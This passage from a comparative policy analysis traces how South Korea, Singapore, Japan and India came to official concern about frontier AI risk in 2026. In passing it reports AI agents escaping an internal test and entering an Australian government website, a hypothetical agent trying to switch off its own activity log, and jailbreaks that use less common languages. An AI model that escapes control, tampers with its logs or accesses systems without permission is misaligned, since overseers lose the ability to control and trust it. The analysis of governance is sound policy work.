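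In November public attention was again elsewhere, on students who used AI to cheat in exams and on fears about the national university entrance exam. Jeon Chang-bae, who heads an AI ethics association, told Pressian that the government had ignored repeated warnings and that South Korea regulated AI less than the United States or China did. He also feared some catastrophic risks, such as killer robots and attacks on public infrastructure, but the specific rules he proposed included long exam bans for cheats and warning lights on smart glasses.

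A cyberattack that disabled hospitals and the power grid could kill many people, and the August bill on high-risk models would cover that danger. Concern about loss of control is harder to find outside the institute and a few researchers. The institute's tests of autonomous behaviour and its request for an isolated facility are good evidence that its staff take the problem seriously. But the government has not yet guaranteed them access to new models or given them the power to stop a release. The ministry may also extend the grace period beyond January 2027.

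## Singapore: a small state's turn to frontier safety

South Korea has AI developers to protect as well as influence to gain abroad, so it is hard to tell which motive mattered more. Singapore has no frontier lab. Its government has built two open models for the region, SEA-LION and MERaLiON. But in June 2026 Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the country's advantage lay in testing and scaling AI applications, not in building the largest models (The Online Citizen, *Wong positions Singapore as AI application hub as global order fractures*, 2026). About three quarters of Singapore's citizens are of Chinese descent. Yet the country began working on tests for frontier models in 2023, and in September 2026 its foreign minister warned the United Nations about loss of control.

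The explanations make very different predictions about such a country.

| Explanation | Prediction for Singapore |
|---|---|
| Culture | Little concern, slow growth roughly in step with China, and worries mostly about relationships with machines |
| A country's own labs | Little concern at any time |
| Exposure to foreign models | Concern from April 2026, first about banks and cybersecurity and later about loss of control |
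| Effective-altruist money | Little official interest until local groups had grants and results |
| Catch-up logic | Support for strict rules on frontier labs, since few would apply to Singaporean companies |
| Middle-power position | Early conferences, tests and proposals, even if nothing had gone wrong |

### From voluntary tools to the Singapore Consensus

Singapore's early policy was about responsible AI. The 2020 edition of its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework advised companies on using AI accountably, and AI Verify, a voluntary toolkit launched in 2022, lets them check whether a system's results are fair and robust.

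This policy began to cover frontier models at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. GovInsider's *The UK’s AI Safety Summit* reports that Singapore's media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), had partnered with Britain's new safety institute to build tools for evaluating such models. Lee Hsien Loong, then prime minister, said after the summit that countries had to work together on frontier AI and its safeguards, according to EDB's *Better global understanding, cooperation needed for safe, ethical AI development* (2023). In May 2024 the government designated an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University as Singapore's AI Safety Institute, six months before South Korea opened its own.

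On 26 April 2025 Singapore hosted a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The resulting *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AISI, 2025) appeared on 8 May. Participants included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and officials from the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes.

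Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, divided the research into three areas:

- risk assessment, which measures how likely and how severe a harm is;
- development, which covers ways to specify what a system should do, build it accordingly and verify the result;
- control, which covers monitoring a system after deployment and intervening when it misbehaves.

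On control, the Singapore Consensus separated ordinary tools, such as off-switches and user monitoring, from the "AGI and ASI control problem", which concerns systems that may be more capable than their overseers and may actively resist them. Its research proposals included using weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones, ensuring that a system lets authorised people correct it or shut it down, containing risky systems, and using AI that does not act on its own to block an agent's dangerous actions. It reported broad agreement that AI at the time could not escape human control, but no agreement on whether AI might do so within several years.

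The 2025 Consensus is good evidence that Singapore's government was willing to sponsor work on loss of control, but weaker evidence of what Singaporeans thought. Only about one in six listed contributors worked for an institution in Singapore. The introduction also presents safety as a way to help people "embrace AI with confidence", as Singaporean ministers usually do.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* came out of a second meeting, on 18 and 19 May 2026, two months before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. It adds a fourth area, societal resilience, because incidents of misuse and malfunction had shown that prevention alone was not enough. It also describes AI that undermines control as a major practical challenge for safety testing, and calls for clear red lines. A companion report lists ten principles for managing AI agents, including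 that people must be able to interrupt them.

### Agents, Mythos and Parliament

In October 2025 an MP asked how the government planned to regulate AI agents that might behave in unforeseen ways. The digital ministry, MDDI (2025), replied that existing laws, such as the data protection and broadcasting acts, covered many AI risks. Three months later the minister, Josephine Teo, launched a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. She advised companies to start with uses that are not very high-risk, according to The Star's *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents* (2026). Under the framework, organisations should monitor what agents do and require human approval for high-risk tasks. In May 2026 the opposition MP Sylvia Lim asked what would lead the government to turn the framework into enforceable standards, and MDDI (2026) described it as guidance.

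Some MPs asked about more dramatic dangers than ministers usually discussed. In February 2026 one asked what safeguards existed against "rogue sentient AI" in defence, finance and transport. MDDI (2026) replied that the government had not specifically studied the question and that there was no evidence that today's systems were sentient. After Anthropic announced Mythos, MPs asked more practical questions. On 5 May they asked whether such models could disrupt critical infrastructure and whether this was a new kind of systemic financial risk (MDDI, 2026). Another MP asked whether the government or any bank in Singapore had access to Mythos (Workers' Party, *Written answers to WP's oral questions and written questions*, 2026).

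On 5 August, two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, MDDI (2026) responded to an MP's question about OpenAI's models carrying out cyberattacks autonomously. The ministry referred the MP to its answer from May. This may have been parliamentary routine, but it suggests that officials did not yet think the break-in required a new policy.

### Three weeks in autumn

Ministers became much more outspoken in September. On 17 September, five days after Dario Amodei's essay, Teo argued that civil aviation could grow only because thousands of standards governed aircraft, airspace and airports. Without them, she wrote, neither passengers nor crew would board. She did not announce a regulator, but said that AI would need similar arrangements "in time to come" and that the practical work had to begin now. Lee reports that for Singapore this meant developing ways to test AI systems, improving its ability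 to evaluate advanced models and giving companies practical guidance.

On 22 September, Wong joined the call for control of frontier models and said that AI must remain under human control. Two days later Tan Kiat How, Teo's deputy, said that countries should agree on when a model's capabilities call for extra safeguards. He was especially concerned about models that could assist in advanced cyberattacks or biological research, or act on their own. *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (Lee, 2026) quotes him as suggesting limits on access to dangerous capabilities and on the tools a model can reach. These measures would not limit how powerful a model may become.

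Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan was the bluntest, saying at the Asia Society in New York that anyone who claimed absolute control of an AI's kill switch, even its creator, "is fooling you". He called loss of control "a very real risk" but added that he was no "doomsdayer", according to IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026). On 26 September he told the UN General Assembly that AI posed three kinds of danger: loss of control, the use of AI to make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, and political and economic disruption. He proposed exploring a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards, which could set out general principles and create institutions, as the climate convention did. But *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he thought it was too late to halt AI, given superpower rivalry and the money at stake.

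The domestic response was more modest. On 6 October Teo's ministry said it was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI, and that people should remain in control "where it matters". The next day Tan said the government was reviewing its frameworks to account for more autonomous agents. The title of CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) shows that the government was still preparing to use agents itself. It had not announced a law on frontier models.

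### The incident-reporting pilot

Singapore made its most specific proposal on 28 October, at a virtual meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission. Wong pointed out that people learn about the safety of frontier models from the developers, although governments and businesses also see failures when they use the models. Some of these failures are near misses that harm nobody and may not fall under existing reporting rules. He argued that others could learn from them, as in aviation.

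According to AsiaOne, interested countries would first agree on common categories of incident and on what information to share. They would then collect and exchange reports securely and find out what works before considering a wider system. Participation would be voluntary. Under the pilot, for example, a Singaporean hospital might report that a technician had stopped an AI agent from switching off its own activity log, and a regulator in Oslo could warn Norwegian hospitals that use the same model. Finland and Norway, which hosted the meeting, said that expert talks would follow but set no timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026).

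Reports from users would make governments less dependent on developers, but only for incidents that users can see. OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test. Another OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website in June, and Australia's prime minister did not reveal it until 23 September. Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, K Shanmugam, addressed this problem more directly on 13 October. After meeting OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon, he asked them for early warning and real-time information about what had happened (AsiaOne, *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning*, 2026), though they had no obligation to agree.

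### Which cause fits

Singapore's diplomatic role best explains its early start. The country partnered with Britain in 2023 and hosted the scientists in 2025, before the incidents and Mythos. It also had practice as a convener. Teo (2026) noted in *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo* that a country of 6 million people had become the convener of the UN's Forum of Small States more than 30 years ago, and that the forum still had about 108 members. Scientists from rival powers may also find it easier to meet in Singapore than in Washington or Beijing. But this role did not change between August and September 2026, so it can't explain why ministers suddenly spoke more plainly. The UN meeting in late September gave Balakrishnan an occasion to do so, but Teo had already written her post.

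Reliance on imported models explains much of what officials worried about in 2026. Shanmugam said, "We are all now dependent on these major tech companies." The questions in May were about banks and infrastructure, and loss of control became prominent later, as the argument from exposure predicts. Officials apparently didn't need direct contact with a dangerous model to become concerned. Singapore was not on the published list of countries with access to Mythos, and CNA reported in October that government agencies had suffered no known attack by an unsupervised agent. However, exposure can't explain the 2025 Consensus, which discussed controlling superintelligence a year before Mythos.

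The summer's incidents probably mattered, but the ministry's answer of 5 August suggests that they had no immediate effect. By mid-September Meta and Google had disclosed incidents of their own, and the heads of several frontier labs had endorsed a slowdown. The dates don't show whether the growing number of incidents or the labs' warnings had more effect on Teo and Wong. The cause of Shanmugam's request is clearer, since he made it three weeks after the Australian revelation and asked for what Australia had lacked.

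Singapore's capable civil service made it easier to act. IMDA could organise a scientific conference, and Chee reports that IMDA was testing AI agents in isolated environments with Google and two other state agencies. But the civil service was just as capable in 2022, and Japan and South Korea also have strong ones. This capability therefore helps explain how quickly Singapore turned its worries into proposals, but not why it had them.

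Grants don't explain Singapore's turn to frontier safety, because its government was working with Britain well before the Singapore AI Safety Hub got its 2025 grant. But the funding explanation is partly right about the influence of people from safety organisations. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on extinction risk, helped coordinate the writing of the first Consensus. The institute and Concordia AI both had staff in the secretariat for the second. Four people from the Singapore hub contributed to the 2026 edition, as did Jaan Tallinn, whose fund had supported the hub. These groups probably affected what the Consensus contained, but only because Singapore's government had invited them.

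Simple catch-up logic explains only part of Singapore's position. It correctly predicts that Singapore, which has no frontier labs, would support mandatory tests for them. It also predicts that Singapore would welcome a slowdown by the leaders, but Balakrishnan did not. The logic counts only the growth that a country loses by slowing its own development. Singapore hopes to earn money by applying other countries' models, so it would lose something if those models improved more slowly. Shanmugam, another Singaporean minister, compared advanced cybersecurity AI to powerful weapons and thought there was reason to control who gets it. South Korea responded to restricted access by planning more models of its own, whereas Shanmugam defended restrictions in principle, even though they could one day exclude Singapore.

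Singapore and China moved at about the same time, as the cultural explanation predicted. China published its latest AI safety framework on 14 September, three days before Teo's post. But both governments changed position quickly, and so did Norway's and Finland's, which suggests that all four were reacting to the same news. Also, the concern was about weapons, cyberattacks and kill switches rather than emotional attachment to chatbots.

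### Beyond the ministries

There is little sign that the change had spread far beyond officials by November. The AI Safety Institute's page for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also lists the institute's own work. In one project, participants from 14 countries tested whether AI applications leaked data in English and regional languages. In another, the institute and its South Korean counterpart tested whether agents could complete routine work without leaking data. Both projects are useful, but they concern reliability and privacy. Academics from several Singaporean universities contributed to the Consensus, but agreeing that a problem deserves research does not mean their laboratories have started working on it.

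There is even less evidence about the public, because Ipsos did not ask Singaporeans about catastrophe. MPs' questions show that some politicians were worried before ministers spoke out, though mostly about banks and public services. Singaporeans have high trust in their government, so they may rely on officials to worry about AI for them.

Even officials soon returned to the familiar language of adoption. On 4 November Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state at the digital ministry, told Parliament that Singapore was developing safeguards and standards for agents to support their wider use, according to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?' Singapore working on safeguards as adoption grows* (2026). This is consistent with Balakrishnan's argument that rules let countries move faster. But Singapore has done much more to name catastrophic risks than to impose binding duties at home.

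### What one city can prove

Singapore shows that a government can take loss of control seriously without having a frontier lab, and that a mostly Chinese-heritage population does not prevent this. But a single case is not enough to tell which of Singapore's advantages another country would need.

Singapore is unusual in that one party has governed it since 1959, so ministers can agree on a position quickly. Its officials also work in English, so they don't face the language barrier that Japanese organisers described. A defender of the cultural explanation could add that many senior officials studied in Britain or the United States and may have absorbed Western ideas about machines there. That would support a claim about elite education, but not one about Confucian or Buddhist heritage.

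Taiwan would make a useful comparison. It shares much of Singapore's cultural heritage and has a capable civil service, but it has a large chip industry and no seat at the United Nations. If diplomatic opportunities were decisive in Singapore, Taiwan's government should have been slower than Singapore's to take up frontier safety, even though both received the same alarming news.

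## Japan and India: where concern grew later or took another form

Official concern rose in both South Korea and Singapore, so those two cases alone can't show why it rises. Japan and India, which got the same news in July and September 2026, provide the needed comparison. Neither was on the launch-day list that the President of the Republic of Finland published for the September call, although the call stayed open to other leaders.

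India is much poorer than Japan, but it has far more English speakers and close ties to Silicon Valley. Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft both grew up in India.

### How far each country lagged

| Measure of salience | Japan | India |
|---|---|---|
| Public worry | Low, with little excitement either | Rising fast, with 63% nervous in 2026 |
| Expert belief | No good survey | No good survey |
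| Research output | About 60 known researchers, few of them paid for it | Official projects mostly on bias and privacy |
| Official wording | Self-replicating models in 2023, loss of control in November 2026 | Loss of control in 2025 guidelines, but not in the 2026 summit declaration |
| Institutions and budgets | Safety institute since February 2024, with ¥8.8 billion in its latest supplementary budget | Safety institute announced in January 2025, with little money for safety |
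| Diplomatic commitments | Paris Declaration | Neither of the two 2026 texts |

Japan lagged in AI safety research and domestic regulation, but it opened its AI safety institute nine months before South Korea did. India lagged in building institutions and in diplomacy, although its public was more nervous about AI than Japan's.

Both governments had also acknowledged severe risks by May 2024. According to *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a British government press release, ministers from all four countries signed a statement at the Seoul summit warning about chemical and biological weapons. The leaders' text from the same summit, the *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024), lists Japan, South Korea and Singapore but not India.

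### Japan's early start abroad

Japan chaired the G7 in 2023 and launched the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of talks on advanced AI. On 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, the G7 governments published a voluntary code of conduct for developers. They asked companies to check whether their models could copy themselves, train other models, or help people make weapons of mass destruction.

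Japan's AI safety institute focused on less extreme risks. Its September 2024 evaluation guide covers ten topics, including harmful output, misinformation, fairness, privacy and robustness. One topic, high-risk or unintended use, could include weapons, but none is mainly about whether people can stop or correct a system.

Japan's parliament passed a law in May 2025 to promote AI. It requires companies to cooperate with government policy but contains no fines, computing threshold or compulsory tests. On the scale that gave South Korea's law 7 out of 12, Japan's would get about 4, with 1 point for hazards such as crime and data leaks, none for thresholds and tests, 1 for duties, and 2 for a new headquarters under the prime minister.

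Foreign models then affected Japanese policy quickly. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reports that in June 2026 the government released a draft revision of its basic AI plan, when the plan was only about six months old. Officials had Mythos in mind when they wrote about the growing risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks, and they wanted to work more closely with foreign agencies and AI developers. The draft also promised to support technology that detects AI-generated content, a more familiar concern. It came a month before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in.

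In October the institute and other public bodies turned to technical work. 春夏冬 (2026), in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*, reports that 30 people attended the first joint workshop of the Japanese and South Korean institutes, where the Koreans presented their model evaluations. A few days later the state research institute NICT and two companies, Preferred Networks and Sakura Internet, announced a platform that would keep testing generative AI with provocative questions. They hope to run it from the next financial year, according to 日本時事新聞's *生成AIを「きわどい質問」で点検し続ける基盤、来年度の運用目指す NICT・PFN・さくら* (2026). Such questions test what a model will say, so they would probably miss an agent that evades its operators. A Tokyo company is building a frontier-model test environment for the safety institute and the Cabinet Office, and that work is more relevant to such evasion.

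In November Prime Minister Takaichi called loss of control a security challenge, and Japan signed the Paris Declaration. She also stressed the need to make innovation easier while dealing with the risks, according to *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting*.

### Why Japan's rules at home stayed mild

Japanese diplomats helped write a warning about self-replicating models in 2023, even though Japan should be the best case for the cultural explanation. The Japanese public is not especially enthusiastic about AI, and studies have not found it unusually fond of robots. Japan also prepares for rare disasters, with earthquake drills in schools and sea walls against tsunamis that may come once in several generations.

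The structural explanation doesn't easily account for Japan either, because the country had money, an alliance with Washington and early contact with the AI labs. OpenAI had a security agreement with Japan before it had one with South Korea. Anthropic signed a memorandum with Japan's AI safety institute in October 2025, when it opened its Tokyo office.

The language barrier that Japanese organisers described and Japan's career structures are both plausible obstacles. Japanese ministries usually rotate officials every two or three years, and large companies often prefer generalists, so a specialist in loss of control over AI has poor career prospects. Both obstacles help explain why the research field is small. But South Korean researchers also have to work in a second language, South Korean ministries also rotate their officials, and neither country has a frontier lab, so these factors can't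 explain why South Korea's law has duties for developers of very powerful models and Japan's doesn't.

Timing may partly explain why Japan's AI law is less strict than South Korea's. South Korea's National Assembly passed its law in December 2024, soon after two AI safety summits and the debate over California's AI safety bill. Japan's parliament passed its law five months later, when Donald Trump was back in office and the United States was warning other countries against strict AI rules. The two laws may also differ less in practice than on paper, because Japanese companies tend to treat ministry guidance as binding.

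Japan's experience with nuclear power shows how hard it is to separate culture from institutions. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired parliament's investigation, blamed Japanese habits such as "reflexive obedience". But his commission also found that regulators had grown too close to the power companies, and the main regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear energy. In 2012 the government replaced that regulator with an independent authority, which makes sense only if institutions were a large part of the problem. Japan's AI safety institute is similarly part of an agency under the industry ministry, which also promotes AI. If the government made the institute independent and it then became much more outspoken, that would be good evidence for the structural explanation.

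Dependence on foreign AI worries Japanese companies as well as officials. Japan Today's *Most high-performance AI models* reports that Japan relies almost entirely on foreign products for the advanced AI in its cyber defences. It also cites a survey in which 67% of corporate cybersecurity staff had concerns about their data. Tasuku Kashiwamura of the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute recommends using open-source models to prepare, among other measures. Using these models would reduce dependence but do little about the risk of losing control of AI.

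### India before the July incidents

India's safety institute exists mostly as a network. In January 2025 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced a hub that would give research work to universities and other partners. The IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme, had already chosen projects on subjects such as bias, privacy and removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. When the cabinet approved the mission in 2024, it allotted about ₹205 million ($2.5 million) of the ₹104 billion budget, or 0.2%, to safe and trusted AI.

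Twenty months after Vaishnaw's announcement, the Hindustan Times published an opinion piece titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026). It described such institutes as bodies that test models for risk and develop the science of measuring it. The title suggests that the existing network had not become such an institute.

In November 2025 India's IT ministry published AI governance guidelines drafted by a committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. The committee included loss of control among its categories of risk, alongside malicious use, discrimination and threats to national security. But it also made "innovation over restraint" one of its seven principles, and it did not think India needed a separate AI law yet. The guidelines would get 3 points for hazards on the scale above but only 1 for duties, since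 they are recommendations.

Prime Minister Narendra Modi had been more dismissive. At the Paris summit in February 2025, he acknowledged that some people feared machines more intelligent than humans, but said that only humans held the key to their own future.

India hosted the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Almost 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration. Its themes included access to AI resources, economic growth, skills, science and energy efficiency. Signatories favoured voluntary measures and a shared collection of tools and benchmarks for secure and trusted AI. They did not mention loss of control or mass-casualty weapons.

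That omission is weak evidence of what Indian officials believed. The head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI, and he probably would not have signed a text that demanded mandatory tests. Participants could also discuss catastrophic risk outside the main declaration. AI Safety Asia had invited Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist known for his warnings about loss of control, to speak on "AI Red Lines" at its planned session for ministers. It also hoped to help host a reception for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

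Frontier developers made separate commitments at the summit to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. Multilingual tests can matter for catastrophic risk because researchers have got models to answer dangerous requests in less common languages after the models refused them in English. *Strengthening global AI safety* describes an earlier challenge, organised by Singapore with participants from India and Japan, that tested models for regional languages and values.

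### The reasons Indians gave

Development is the most common explanation for India's lower concern about catastrophic risk. In CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026), analysts argue that India is not yet advancing the frontier of AI, so wider use of AI and its consequences are more immediate concerns than an existential threat. This resembles the catch-up argument, applied to users such as farmers and small businesses, who might lose a useful tool.

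Indian officials were also concerned with defending software and getting access to a powerful model. On 13 July 2026, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, the IT ministry's top official, S. Krishnan, said that India was discussing access to Mythos with Anthropic and the American authorities. American export restrictions were the main obstacle. According to IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026), the national computer emergency team had meanwhile set up a "war room" to search software for flaws using other models, which offered about 60–70% of Mythos's capabilities.

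Many Indians also put present harms first. In February 2026, shortly before the summit, the government tightened its binding rules on AI-generated content, requiring labels and giving platforms three hours to remove unlawful material after an official order. The government was therefore willing to regulate AI when it considered a harm urgent. Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026) reports that experts called in October for India's own rules on deepfakes, cyberattacks and other AI risks.

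The incidents did change the debate. In August, Business Standard's *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026) called frontier AI a systemic operational and geopolitical risk and urged India to improve its ability to evaluate the technology. A month later, the newspaper's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) reported renewed debate about binding oversight and independent testing.

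Ravindran had led the work on India's 2025 guidelines. In *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, Ravindran and Joshi (2026) traced the incidents to the economics of the labs, which had raised money on the promise of artificial general intelligence. They pointed out that OpenAI had turned off safeguards to measure what its agents could do, and then had no way to observe what was happening. They called the guidelines thoughtful but wanted independent system checks, rules for different levels of access, and mandatory incident reporting. Ravindran's committee had already listed loss of control as a risk, but he now wanted India to do more about it.

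The government was slower. On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. On 6 December it was still delayed, and the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). Perhaps officials had begun to take these models more seriously, but ministries often miss deadlines, and the stated reason may have been an excuse.

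### What India's ties to Silicon Valley didn't do

India is a difficult case for the argument from distance. Its researchers can read English-language warnings as soon as they appear, and many have friends or former classmates in Californian technology companies. If contact with the industry were enough to spread concern, India should have been ahead of Japan and South Korea.

A defender of this argument could reply that much of India's contact with frontier labs is not the kind that raises concern. An Indian engineer who sees a model behave dangerously inside a lab usually lives in the United States, and may discuss it with American colleagues and journalists rather than officials in Delhi. Within India, the labs are mainly interested in a huge market. This reply is plausible, but it narrows the argument, which now predicts that concern will rise if labs hire safety researchers in Bengaluru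 or let Indian officials test unreleased models, and that more sales offices will have little effect.

Language can't explain a lack of Western funding in India either, because applicants there can write to donors in English. They may still have been outside donors' networks, but the Indian government had its own money and chose to spend very little of it on safety. There is also no sign that a grant led Ravindran to ask for mandatory reporting.

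Cultural accounts barely cover India, and it would be easy to invent one afterwards because Hindu tradition could be used to explain either optimism or concern about AI. Someone could attribute India's optimism to Hindu ideas about spirit in all things. If Indian officials had instead been the first to warn about loss of control, writers could have cited the well-known Hindu story of Bhasmasura. In that story, the god Shiva grants a demon the power to burn anyone to ashes by touching their head, and the demon immediately tries it on Shiva.

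### The four countries compared

| Predictor | What it expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Culture | Slow change, slowest of all in Japan | Japan opened the first institute of the four and signed in Paris |
| Domestic labs | Most concern in South Korea, least in Singapore | Singapore's ministers gave the plainest warnings |
| Exposure to foreign models | Cybersecurity worries from April 2026, then loss of control | Cybersecurity work grew in all four, but some officials had named loss of control earlier |
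| Effective-altruist money | More concern where grants went, mainly Singapore | Singapore said most, but its government began before the grants |
| Catch-up logic | Support for rules on frontier labs, but not for limits at home | India and South Korea resisted limits but did not sign the September call |
| Middle-power position | Offers to host, test and mediate | All four hosted a major AI meeting or hoped to, but signed different texts |

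The cultural explanation does not account for the order in which the countries acted. It better explains why Japan's domestic policy stayed mild, but the timing of the law and the institute's place under the industry ministry could also explain that.

Exposure to foreign models explains why Japan revised its plan in June and why India wanted Mythos in July, but not how much each government did. Japan had closer formal ties to the labs than Singapore, yet Singapore's ministers spoke more bluntly and earlier in the autumn.

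A lack of grants is a better explanation for the small number of independent researchers in Japan than anything governments did. A desire to catch up could explain India's preference for innovation, but it should also have led India to welcome mandatory tests for American labs. India may have kept quiet because it was trying to get a model from one of those labs. Winter-Levy and colleagues distinguish middle powers deeply embedded in the AI supply chain from those mainly exposed to AI's effects. India is closer to the second group, so it has less to bargain with if Washington refuses.

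The middle-power explanation predicted that these governments would want a role, but not what they would use it for. Singapore convened scientists to discuss control, while India made access to AI a main theme of its summit. The middle-power explanation also doesn't explain why Japan signed the Paris Declaration and South Korea apparently didn't. The version of the declaration that Government.nl published credits the Hiroshima process with some of the groundwork, which gave Japan a reason to support it. But it also credits the commitments companies made at the Seoul summit, so South Korea had much the same reason. Japan still differs from South Korea in belonging to the G7, and three other G7 members signed.
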